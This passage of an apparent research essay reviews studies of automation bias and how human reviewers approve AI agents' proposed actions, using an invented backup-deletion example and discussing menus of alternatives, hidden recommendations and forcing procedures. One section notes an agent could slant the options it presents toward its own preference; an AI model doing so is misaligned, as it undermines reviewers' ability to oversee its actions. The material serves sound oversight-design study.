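When the AI's suggestions were right, the radiologists' experience made almost no difference. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got over half of the images wrong. A hospital that judged its radiologists only while the AI was working well might conclude that it didn't need the experienced ones.

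### Why the pilots' experience didn't show

The pilots in the flight-planning experiment averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and Layton, Smith and McCoy saw no apparent link between the pilots' experience and performance. This seems to conflict with the results for programmers and radiologists, but there are several ways to reconcile them.

One possible explanation for the difference is that all thirty pilots were already experts, whereas the programmers ranged from beginners who could read and write simple scripts to people who wrote complex programs comfortably. Perhaps skill matters a lot up to some level and very little after that. The radiologists' results are evidence against this as a general rule, because the largest improvement was between the moderately and the very experienced.

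Flying hours may also be a poor measure of the skill the pilots needed, because most of that time isn't spent comparing routes around a storm. A programmer's rating of their own Python skill is a rough measure too, but it concerns the ability needed to find the defect.

The experiment also had only thirty pilots, so it could easily have missed a real correlation of 0.34, the same as among the programmers. In a group that size, a correlation of 0.34 would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

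The pilots may also have had the right knowledge without using it. Any experienced pilot knows that a forecast can be wrong, but those who looked at a computer-generated route on the national map said little about this. The professional testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment may have had the same problem. A skilled reviewer can recognise a fault but still needs something to make them look for it. I think this and the small sample explain most of the apparent conflict.

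### Familiarity with the tool and with its failures

Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between participants' experience with AI agents and whether they fixed silent defects. Participants who often delegated long tasks to agents were no more thorough than those who rarely did. With 36 people, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result makes sense. Regular use teaches people how to phrase a request and what the agent usually does with it, but not, for example, that a refund should reduce a customer's balance.

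Practice with a tool may help more if the tool sometimes fails. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students and later excluded one. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the cause and recommended a repair. The students had first learned to diagnose faults by hand, and the researchers warned them all that the aid could fail and told them to check it.

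During practice, half of the students also saw the aid miss two out of ten faults. In the test, the aid missed two more faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the students who had seen it miss faults in practice, 18% overlooked the first one in the test, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. By the second missed fault, the two groups were almost level, at 18% and 22%. The second group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in practice. That is acceptable in a simulation, but at work the first failure might be the loss of the July backup.

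The practice did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis, which 74% of them accepted, in almost equal numbers from each group. It had taught them to keep monitoring the system when the aid reported no fault, but not to doubt the aid's diagnoses. An earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found the reverse. Trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told about them, but they didn't monitor the system any more closely when the aid reported no fault.

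People seem to learn a specific lesson from each kind of failure. An engineer who has seen an agent delete the wrong folder will probably check folder names from then on, but may still believe the agent when it reports that all tests passed. Training would therefore have to include every kind of failure a reviewer should catch, and nobody can list them all in advance for an agent that does many different jobs.

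More checking helps only if people then reject wrong advice. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested this on 88 engineering students with a similar simulation. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave each student either five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, after an earlier failure |
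|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Overall, seeing an early failure cut acceptance of the wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. This is the best evidence here that training of any kind reduces harmful approvals. But nearly all of the benefit came from the shorter sessions. After twenty correct diagnoses, the number who accepted the wrong one differed by only one person between the two groups. These numbers are too small to show that the effect wears off. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure still checked slightly more of the relevant readings, 97% against 92%. However, a reviewer of an agent's commands may see hundreds of harmless requests after a training exercise.

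The table also shows that a longer run of correct diagnoses didn't make people more likely to accept the wrong one. Six of 44 accepted it after five correct diagnoses and five of 44 after twenty.

Five of the eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Reichenbach and colleagues think four of them looked at the readings without taking them in. Training people to open the right screens would not have helped these students, and they would have looked like careful reviewers in a log of their clicks.

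### Instruction about automation bias

The students in both experiments were told to check the aid, but in the first experiment about three quarters still accepted its wrong diagnosis, so a brief warning evidently isn't enough. Physicians in a more recent trial had received much more instruction.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol for a trial of physicians in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate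 errors in three of the six cases.

Three other physicians, who didn't know which group a participant was in, graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Physicians with error-free recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those with the flawed set did so in 76.1%.

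These averages include the three cases in which the advice had no errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice were right about 62% of the time on the other three. The flawed advice affected their answers, but they didn't simply copy it.

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse. The trial shows only that twenty hours of instruction doesn't make people immune.

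The trial also doesn't isolate automation bias as well as its title suggests. The comparison group had correct advice, so the difference between the groups combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. Suppose that physicians working alone would diagnose a case correctly 70% of the time, rising to 90% with correct advice and falling to 60% with wrong advice. The gap between the groups would be 30 percentage points, but wrong advice would have caused only 10 of them. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a group that worked without ChatGPT.

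*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." The evidence here supports this if it means that training cannot eliminate the bias. But training can reduce it, since seeing a single failure lowered the number of students who accepted a wrong diagnosis from nine to two.

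Instruction might help more if it taught people which of their own impressions to rely on. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, but their average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. It was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed another rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. Reviewers may therefore learn more by asking themselves whether they checked less than usual than by asking whether they are sure. However, participants gave these ratings after finishing, so finding a defect may itself have made them feel more thorough.

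### Call workers who overrode a wrong score

The most favourable evidence about trained people comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that summarised each family's records as a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

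The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect histories. Most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 referrals to compare the displayed scores with the correct ones and see what the workers had done.

Workers often acted as if they had seen the correct score. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the true score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers' choices weren't arbitrary. The workers also took the tool into account, because after its introduction they sent more of the highest-scoring cases for investigation and fewer of the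 low-scoring ones.

Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Of all cases labelled mandatory, they sent 66% for investigation, compared with 57% of those that should not have had the label. Needing a supervisor's approval to overrule the label may have discouraged them, which would be an example of the personal downside that McLaughlin and Spiess describe to overruling a recommendation. Workers may also have thought that an unnecessary investigation was a smaller mistake than leaving a child in danger.

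The workers had heard the call, which the tool didn't take into account. They could also open the county's records, which still showed the correct history. If the tool had counted a family's earlier referrals as zero, for example, a worker could see the real number. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to interpret hundreds of items of raw data.

The tool displayed only a score, not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records. They would then have been checking the tool against its own mistaken data. An engineer who relies on an agent's summary of the backup folder has the same problem.

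The study counted a score as "wrong" if it differed from what the tool should have calculated. A worker who sent a case for investigation because the call was alarming would therefore appear to have corrected the score, perhaps without suspecting any error. This protects children just as well, but it makes the study stronger evidence for the value of independent information than for workers' ability to notice mistakes. The study also can't separate the effects of the call, the records and the workers' earlier training, because most workers presumably had all three.

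Later research on child welfare supports the idea that workers contribute something of their own. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment that randomised which families' cases workers could use an algorithmic tool for. Harm to children fell when workers had access to the tool. The workers showed no sign of following its predictions mechanically, and their discussions shifted towards topics that its inputs didn't cover. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that in Allegheny County, the algorithmic tool alone would have made more racially unequal decisions than the workers did.

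Allegheny's call workers are better placed than most people who approve an agent's actions. They have their own decision to make and evidence to base it on, and the score is one more piece of evidence. A reviewer at an approval step usually starts from the agent's decision and sees the evidence the agent gathered. The Allegheny results support giving reviewers separate access to the facts, but they don't justify expecting the same performance from someone who sees only a prompt to approve or reject.

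### Whether reviewers lose the skills they need

De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after the tool was introduced will do as well as those who learned without it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are pessimistic about the equivalent question for AI agents, arguing in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer."

This argument extends Bainbridge's worry about plant operators to people who delegate work to an agent. They have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider other explanations, so they get worse at both, and newcomers may never learn to do the work at all. As their judgement weakens, reviewers approve more readily. A developer who treats approvals as a sign of good work may then train the agent to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next proposal harder to judge.

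The argument depends on two claims: that using agents reduces people's skill in the task, and that less skilled people catch fewer bad proposals. The results for programmers and radiologists are decent evidence for the second, although they compare different people, not the same people before and after losing a skill.

The first claim has weaker support. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research on skill loss and reduced critical thinking, developers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. The essay research is about writing. Reduced brain activity would be unsurprising in people who were doing less of the work, and it doesn't show that they would later miss an error. Personal accounts are more relevant. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that their coding skills were "getting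 rusty" because they generated everything with AI. But people can misjudge how much they have forgotten and whether it affects their reviewing.

Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that heavy users of agents catch fewer defects than light users, as we would expect if agents eroded skill quickly. This isn't strong evidence against the argument, because better programmers may use agents most, which would hide a loss of skill. Settling the question would require following the same reviewers for months and measuring how many bad proposals they catch, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe no study that does this.

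They consider the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Both points are good reasons to think that overseeing agents is difficult, but neither shows that overseeing them makes people less skilled. The prediction seems plausible to me, particularly for newcomers, but it comes with no reliable estimate of how large the loss of skill would be or how soon it would happen.

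Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that employers train them to decide what deserves scrutiny and to notice when their attention is flagging. They didn't test these measures, and unaided work uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save. But in some jobs the practice would be worthwhile anyway. An engineer who restored the company's data by hand twice a year would learn that the nightly backup files are useless without the last full copy, and would find out whether the backups work.

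## Showing worked-out alternatives instead of one proposal

Skill and attention help a reviewer judge what they are shown, but an approval screen shows only one course of action. The reviewer has to decide whether it is better than doing nothing, and it can pass that test without being the best option available.

### What a correct approval can lose

Suppose refusing the agent's proposal is worth 0 to the company, approving it is worth 6, and an alternative nobody has mentioned is worth 9. A reviewer who approves the proposal picks the better of the two options offered, but the company ends up 3 worse off than it could have been.

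The loss comes from the menu, the set of options the reviewer can choose from. The regret of a menu is the value of the best option available minus the value of the best option shown. A reviewer can also choose badly within the menu, so the total is

*total loss = (best available − best shown) + (best shown − chosen)*

With the approve button, the first term is 9 − 6 = 3 and the second is 0. More careful reading can reduce the 3 only if it leads the reviewer to think of the better course and send the proposal back.

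Adding options can shrink the first term but enlarge the second. Suppose the screen shows three courses, worth 9, 6 and 2. The menu's regret is now 0, but a reviewer who can't tell the courses apart and picks at random gets 5.7 on average, less than the 6 from approving the original proposal. If the reviewer picks the best course with probability *p*, and is otherwise equally likely to pick either of the others, the average is 9*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which is more than 6 only if *p* is above 0.4. So alternatives help only if the reviewer can compare them, which depends on what the screen shows about each.

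### Four ways to deal with a full disk

In the backup example, the agent asked to delete every archive more than ninety days old. It could have shown the engineer this instead, with the figures invented like the rest of the example:

| Course | Effects | What cannot be undone | Cost | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all archives older than 90 days | Disk goes from 94% to 61% full. The large July archive goes too | The deletion, since there are no other copies | Two minutes | Whether newer backups depend on the July archive |
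| Delete only archives from before the July one | Disk goes to 80% full. The July archive and everything after it stay | The loss of the older history | Two minutes | Whether anyone needs data from before July |
| Move all archives older than 90 days to cheaper storage | Disk goes to 61% full. Every archive still exists | Nothing, if the agent checks each copy before removing the original | $15 a month and three hours of copying | Whether the backup program can restore from the new location |
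| Do nothing and ask whoever set up the backups | Disk stays at 94% | Any backup that fails because the disk fills up | A phone call, and perhaps a wait until Monday | How fast the disk will fill over the weekend |

The engineer can benefit from this without knowing how the backups work. The first two courses differ in what happens to the July archive, which gives the engineer a reason to ask why anyone would keep it. The last column contains the question that the original request left out, and the last row lists the person who can answer it.

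The agent doesn't need to understand the backup schedule either. It could single out the July archive for being far larger than its neighbours. But an agent that looks only at dates might miss the difference in size and produce a tidy table that omits the one fact that matters.

A weaker version of the design would keep the original request and add the line "Alternative: move the files to cheaper storage." The engineer would have a finished command and an expected result for the deletion, but would have to look up the alternative's storage price, copying time and effect on restores. Cheaper storage would obviously cost money, while the deletion would seem to cost nothing. The engineer could also approve the deletion with one click, but would have to start again to choose the alternative.

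The engineer would still anchor on the deletion and judge the alternative by how it differs, much as some pilots in the flight-planning experiment rejected a rival route for a single fault. Filling in the same columns for every option puts the permanent loss of the archives next to the $15 a month. This is an argument for working out the alternatives, not an experimental result, and research on related designs supports only parts of it.

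### Asking "what if" and reporting the situation

One approach is to let people develop the alternatives themselves. *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*, by Smith, Layton and McCoy, describes a flight-planning system in which pilots can ask "what if" questions and see how a plan would affect the flight. In one of the paper's design ideas, the computer criticises the pilot's plan when it is clearly questionable, instead of proposing its own.

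An engineer with a similar tool could ask, for each course of action, what would happen if the company then had to restore yesterday's data. The engineer could also set a constraint, such as "we must be able to restore any day from the past month", which would rule out the deletion. Either step would save the July archive, but only if the engineer thought about restoring data. A constraint also can't protect against something the program doesn't represent, such as the forecast's uncertainty in the flight-planning experiment.

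*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) applies this approach to language models. It compares two versions of a system for planning jointly with them, and each participant uses both. One version also lets people give feedback on a particular part of the plan and edit its overall structure. The study examines how people steer a plan, so it doesn't test whether they choose better when they see several plans.

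The software can also describe the situation and leave the choice of action to the person. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display (which shows the condition of the aircraft), and nine had a command display (which shows what the pilot should do).

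Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

A command display for the backups would show "Delete these files". A status display would show that the disk is 94% full, that the last full copy dates from July, and that about 150 later files depend on it. A wrong status report can mislead too, but an engineer who finds one fact wrong can still use the others. However, the pilots had to act quickly, whereas an agent usually waits for approval, so a reviewer may have more time than they did to question a command.

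### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes evaluative AI, in which the software may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones but doesn't have to recommend any. The person picks an option and asks for the evidence for and against it, or for what favours it over another option. The aim is for people to rely on the evidence and to control which options they explore.

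Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this on 302 people, who judged whether each of twelve houses had a low, medium or high price. A statistical model calculated how strongly each feature of a house counted for or against each price:

*weight of evidence = log [ P(feature given this price) ÷ P(feature given another price) ]*

If a feature is twice as common in high-priced houses as in the rest, it has a weight of log 2, or about 0.69, in favour of "high". A negative weight counts against "high". The researchers chose the twelve houses so that the model was wrong about six of them.

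| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence on it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three prices, with the prediction hidden | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the prediction seems to have reduced agreement with the model's mistakes, since people agreed with them about as often whether they saw evidence on one price or on all three. The evidence on the other prices helped people recognise when the model was right. All three groups took about 18 minutes, so the fuller comparison added no measurable time.

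Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with the standard recommendation, the full comparison reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and with correct ones by 6.6. If these differences held at other error rates, and accepting a wrong prediction were as bad as rejecting a correct one, the comparison would do more good than harm only if the AI was wrong more than 24% of the time. That threshold is probably too low, because there were three prices to choose from, so people who rejected a wrong prediction could still choose a wrong price.

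Most agents probably make bad proposals far less often than that. If one proposal in fifty were bad, the same figures would favour the comparison only when an unsafe approval did at least sixteen times as much harm as a false refusal. Losing the company's backups would easily do that much harm, but a clumsy edit to a draft wouldn't.

The evidence can also be wrong. In a follow-up experiment, Le and colleagues asked people to explain their answers. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and some counted strongly against a high one. Everyone in the group that saw evidence on all three prices chose medium, but the actual price was high. An agent that has misunderstood the backups would likewise give misleading evidence about every course of action, and the engineer would have no other account to compare it with.

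Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from a similar design. In the experiment, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four Germans earned more than the median income. Their accuracy was scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. People who could click to see evidence for and against scored 0.230, those with a bare recommendation 0.173, and those with no help 0.200. The differences were not statistically significant, so they don't show that the evidence made estimates less accurate.

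Several features of the experiment could explain why Le and colleagues got a better result. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened all the evidence. People who saw the same evidence without having to click scored 0.185, though this difference could also be chance. The task had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. The model's own score of 0.178 was only a little better than that of people working alone, which left little for any display to add. The clicking matters most for an approval step, because reviewers who already skip the text of a request are unlikely to open an optional panel of alternatives.

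### What a recommendation does to the standard of evidence

Two designs can produce equally accurate decisions but different kinds of mistake. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of sixteen words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI, some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Benk and Miller measured how much evidence people needed before they accepted that the theme was there:

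*threshold = −½ [ Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate) ]*

The hit rate is the share of real themes a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false themes they accept. *Z* converts each share into standard deviations from 50%. Someone who accepts 80% of real themes and 20% of false ones has a threshold of 0. A more cautious person, who accepts 50% and 5%, has a threshold of 0.82.

Accuracy was about the same in every group, but recommendations lowered people's threshold, by 0.19 when shown alone and by 0.34 when shown with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI. Knowing more about the task helped people tell real themes from false ones, but it didn't prevent recommendations from lowering their threshold.

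A lower threshold isn't necessarily worse, although Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". The baseline of 1.16 in their analysis was very cautious, so the recommendations may have moved people closer to the best balance between missed themes and false alarms. The same shift would be more worrying in someone approving deletions, because accepting a bad deletion can do much more harm than refusing a good one.

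### When several options didn't help

The strongest evidence against showing more options comes from intensive care. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose a combination of fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating.

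| Advice | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. Their lead over physicians who saw options to consider could be due to chance, and no group differed significantly from physicians who got no advice. Still, the results are contrary to the expectation that several options would encourage better thinking. Some physicians found the multiple options confusing, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

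The physicians given a single recommendation mostly didn't accept it. When it was poor, they often chose a similar treatment instead, for example by following the advice on fluids but changing the drugs. These adjusted plans were much more likely to be optimal than choices further from the advice. Physicians could make these adjustments because they all chose from a full list of 14 to 16 treatments. The list included the best treatment, so the regret of the menu was zero in every group, and the advice only directed physicians' attention within the list.

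A reviewer who can only approve or refuse a proposal can't adjust it, as the physicians could adjust the recommended treatment. The experiment is therefore good evidence for letting reviewers change a proposal, but weak evidence for giving them a single proposal to approve or refuse. It is also a reason not to list several options without making clear how to choose between them.

The study of 32 pilots in *Beyond Recommendations* shows that even a detailed comparison can mislead. The pilots used a tool in a flight simulator to choose where to land when they couldn't reach their destination. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes the tool's four versions, which all provided data on the surrounding airports. One also recommended airports during an emergency, one gave hints throughout the flight about possible problems at each airport, one did both, and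 one had no AI.

In one scenario, the AI's evaluation made Hanover look like the best airport because it didn't account for heavy traffic there. Significantly more pilots chose Hanover with the recommendations than with the plain data. Pilots who had the hints, with or without recommendations, chose it less often than those who had only recommendations, but more often than those without AI. If the groups were equal, each version had only about eight pilots, so the exact order is uncertain.

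The pilots with recommendations also had data on the other airports, so seeing the alternatives wasn't enough to protect them. Hanover looked best because the AI's evaluation left out one consideration. The comparison of backup courses could fail in the same way if no column covered restoring. The column for unknowns is meant to reduce this risk, but an agent can list only the gaps it has noticed.

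Recommendations didn't save time compared with hints, because pilots had to stop and work out whether the suggestion made sense. Recommendations did save time in one scenario, for pilots who had also had the hints during normal flight. Those pilots had already formed a plan, which the recommendation confirmed. Zhang concludes that a recommendation can be useful if it comes towards the end of a person's own reasoning.

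### Removing the worst options

A system can also help people choose by removing some of their options. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025). In their study, 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles, choosing one burning tile to put out at each step. An AI rated every burning tile, and the system let players choose only from the higher-rated ones.

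The AI's ratings ran from 0 for the worst tile to 1 for the best. Apart from a small random boost to every tile but the best, the rule for including a tile was

*rating ≥ 1 − ε*

If *ε* is 0.1 and four tiles have ratings of 1, 0.94, 0.6 and 0, the player can choose between the first two. Setting *ε* to 0 leaves only the tile the AI rated highest, and setting it to 1 leaves every tile. Players did best when *ε* was about 0.1, scoring 29.7% better than people playing without help and 2.3% better than the AI playing alone.

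Most of the improvement came from the AI. The score depended on how many tiles caught fire. For every 100 tiles that unaided players lost, the AI alone lost about 72 and players with the system lost about 70, so the players' judgement saved about two more. This gain is small but real, and human review often adds nothing to a good automated system.

In terms of menu regret, this design accepts a small risk of hiding the best option in return for fewer bad choices. It worked in the game because the AI's ratings were good and the researchers could try many values of *ε* over 16,000 games. An agent that rated the backup courses by how much space they freed would remove from the menu the one that keeps the July archive on the disk, and the engineer couldn't put it back. Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy task and say high-stakes uses would need further work on safety.

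### The agent still writes the menu

The engineer who sees four options instead of one still depends on the agent for all of them. The agent might present its preferred option alongside weak ones, put it first, or describe it in more detail. It could do any of this without intending to deceive. For example, an agent that has settled on deletion may develop the other options less thoroughly.

Extra options can shift a choice even when they add nothing of value. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) asked 402 physicians whether to keep a patient's current treatment plan or change it. Physicians changed the plan in 44% of decisions when offered one alternative and in 62% when offered two or more. In the opioid painkiller scenario, the figure rose from 31% with one alternative to 55% with two, then stayed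 about the same with three or four.

The alternatives were all anti-inflammatory drugs with similar risks and benefits, so adding a second one hardly improved the best available option. It still made physicians much more likely to switch away from the current plan, which the researchers considered good for patients. An agent could cause a similar shift toward a bad option by splitting one course of action into several near-copies, such as deleting files older than 80, 90 or 100 days.

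This effect may not be reliable. An earlier experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, which Altinger and colleagues set out to re-examine, found the opposite. The share of physicians who changed the plan fell from 47% to 28% when a second alternative was added. Together, the results suggest that the set of options shown can have a large effect that is hard to predict.

One precaution is to have another agent write the alternatives without seeing the first agent's proposal. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) envisage something similar in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, where several models draw on different sources and styles of reasoning and argue about the options. In *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi plans to compare one system that argues for two rival diagnoses with two systems that each argue for one. In a preliminary study, sixteen clinicians judged X-rays unaided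 and then saw an argument for each diagnosis. Fregosi calls the results encouraging, but the planned comparison is still needed to show whether separate sources help.

Suppose each of two agents overlooks the best course 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 16% of the time. If both read the same folder listing and assume that old files are dispensable, both will miss it close to 40% of the time. Giving the second agent different information, such as the backup schedule, may therefore help more than using a different model. Using separate agents also doesn't guarantee honest arguments. In Fregosi's design, the arguments are meant to persuade and needn't be factual.

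Putting the courses of action in random order is easy and stops the agent from always placing its preferred one first. This spreads any advantage of the first position evenly over many requests, but one course still comes first on each request. Random ordering also doesn't improve a weak alternative.

Hiding the agent's preference has better support, from the experiments on house prices and word puzzles. It also has a drawback, since a reviewer who knows less than the agent may do well to follow its advice, and people in the house-price experiment more often disagreed with the model when it was right. A compromise is to reveal the preference after the reviewer has made a provisional choice, which fits Zhang's advice to introduce recommendations late. The preference has to stay hidden until then, though, and the engineer can guess it if only one of the four courses of action comes with a finished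 command.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, instead asks agents to state their preference in a form that others can challenge. The agent records its options, recommendation, reasons, confidence and a falsifier, which is a condition that would have changed the recommendation. For the backups, the falsifier might be "Keep these files if any newer backup depends on them". Checking that condition would have shown the engineer the problem. An agent that didn't know about dependent backups might offer a useless falsifier, such as "Keep these files if the disk has enough space". Lumbroso illustrates the method with a few projects but does not present them as evidence that it improves decisions.

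### Reading time and requests without alternatives

Comparisons often take longer to read than a single recommendation. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people spent 48.5 seconds on each decision when they explored the evidence and 28.9 seconds when they got a bare recommendation. For an engineer with 200 requests a day, that difference would add more than an hour a day. Kornowicz found a smaller difference of about ten seconds. Le and colleagues found none, but they compared the full evidence with a recommendation that already came with an explanation.

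Many requests also have no alternative worth discussing. If an agent asks to run a project's tests, the practical choice is whether to run them. Requiring three courses of action would produce filler, such as running half the tests, and reviewers would learn that the table is usually a waste of time. The agent could instead say that it found no serious alternative and explain why, which would give the reviewer a reason they can at least dispute.

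The menu-regret calculation helps identify which requests justify working out alternatives. If there is a 10% chance that an unseen course is worth 3 more than the proposal, and a 50% chance that the reviewer would choose it if shown, showing the alternatives gains 0.15 on average. That wouldn't justify a minute's reading if the units are minutes of work, but if they are weeks, the average gain is most of a working day.

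### From other settings to agents

None of these experiments compared a single proposal with several worked-out alternatives at the step where a person approves an agent's action. Researchers tested status displays, hints and what-if tools in flight simulations and planning exercises. They tested evidence for and against each option in tasks involving house prices, incomes and word puzzles. They tested lists of treatments on written medical cases and narrowed choices in a game.

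The tests that do involve agents evaluate other designs. In a study by He and colleagues, people could edit the agent's single plan, and *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* compares ways of steering a plan. The Cumulative Consent Ledger was tested on approval requests, but it explains the consequences of one action without offering an alternative.

The results from other settings may not carry over to the review of AI agents. The tasks about houses, incomes and treatments had a fixed list of possible answers, so the researchers knew that the right one was on it. An agent has to come up with the possible actions itself and may miss the best one. Reviewers also see far more requests than the participants in these experiments did, and most of those requests are harmless.

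A direct test would show reviewers the same requests in four formats: the proposal alone, the proposal with every relevant fact about it, the proposal with a line naming the alternatives, and the full comparison. It would score the value of the option they chose and count unsafe approvals. Without the second format, the test couldn't show whether the full comparison helped only because it mentioned the July archive, which a better description of the deletion could have done with much less to read.

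## Changing when, how often and by whom actions are reviewed

A company that can't redesign an agent's approval screen can still change the review procedure. It can ask reviewers to think before they look at a proposed action, send them fewer requests, or add a second reviewer. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but rarely on people approving an agent's actions.

### Deciding before seeing the proposal

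If an early suggestion shapes how a reviewer understands a problem, one remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewer work on the problem first. In the backup example, the agent would report that the disk is 94% full and show the folder listing, but withhold its proposed command until the engineer had written down which files could be removed. While choosing files, the engineer might well ask why the July archive is so much larger than its neighbours.

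*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", procedures meant to make people think before they accept advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer, some waited thirty seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers first analysed the three procedures as a group, then compared them with one another and found no significant differences.

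| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing procedures | 27% | 57% |

The forcing procedures reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but people still did much worse on those meals than people without an AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they chose correctly on about 67% of those meals with a forcing procedure and 72% without one. They also rated the forcing procedures as more complex.

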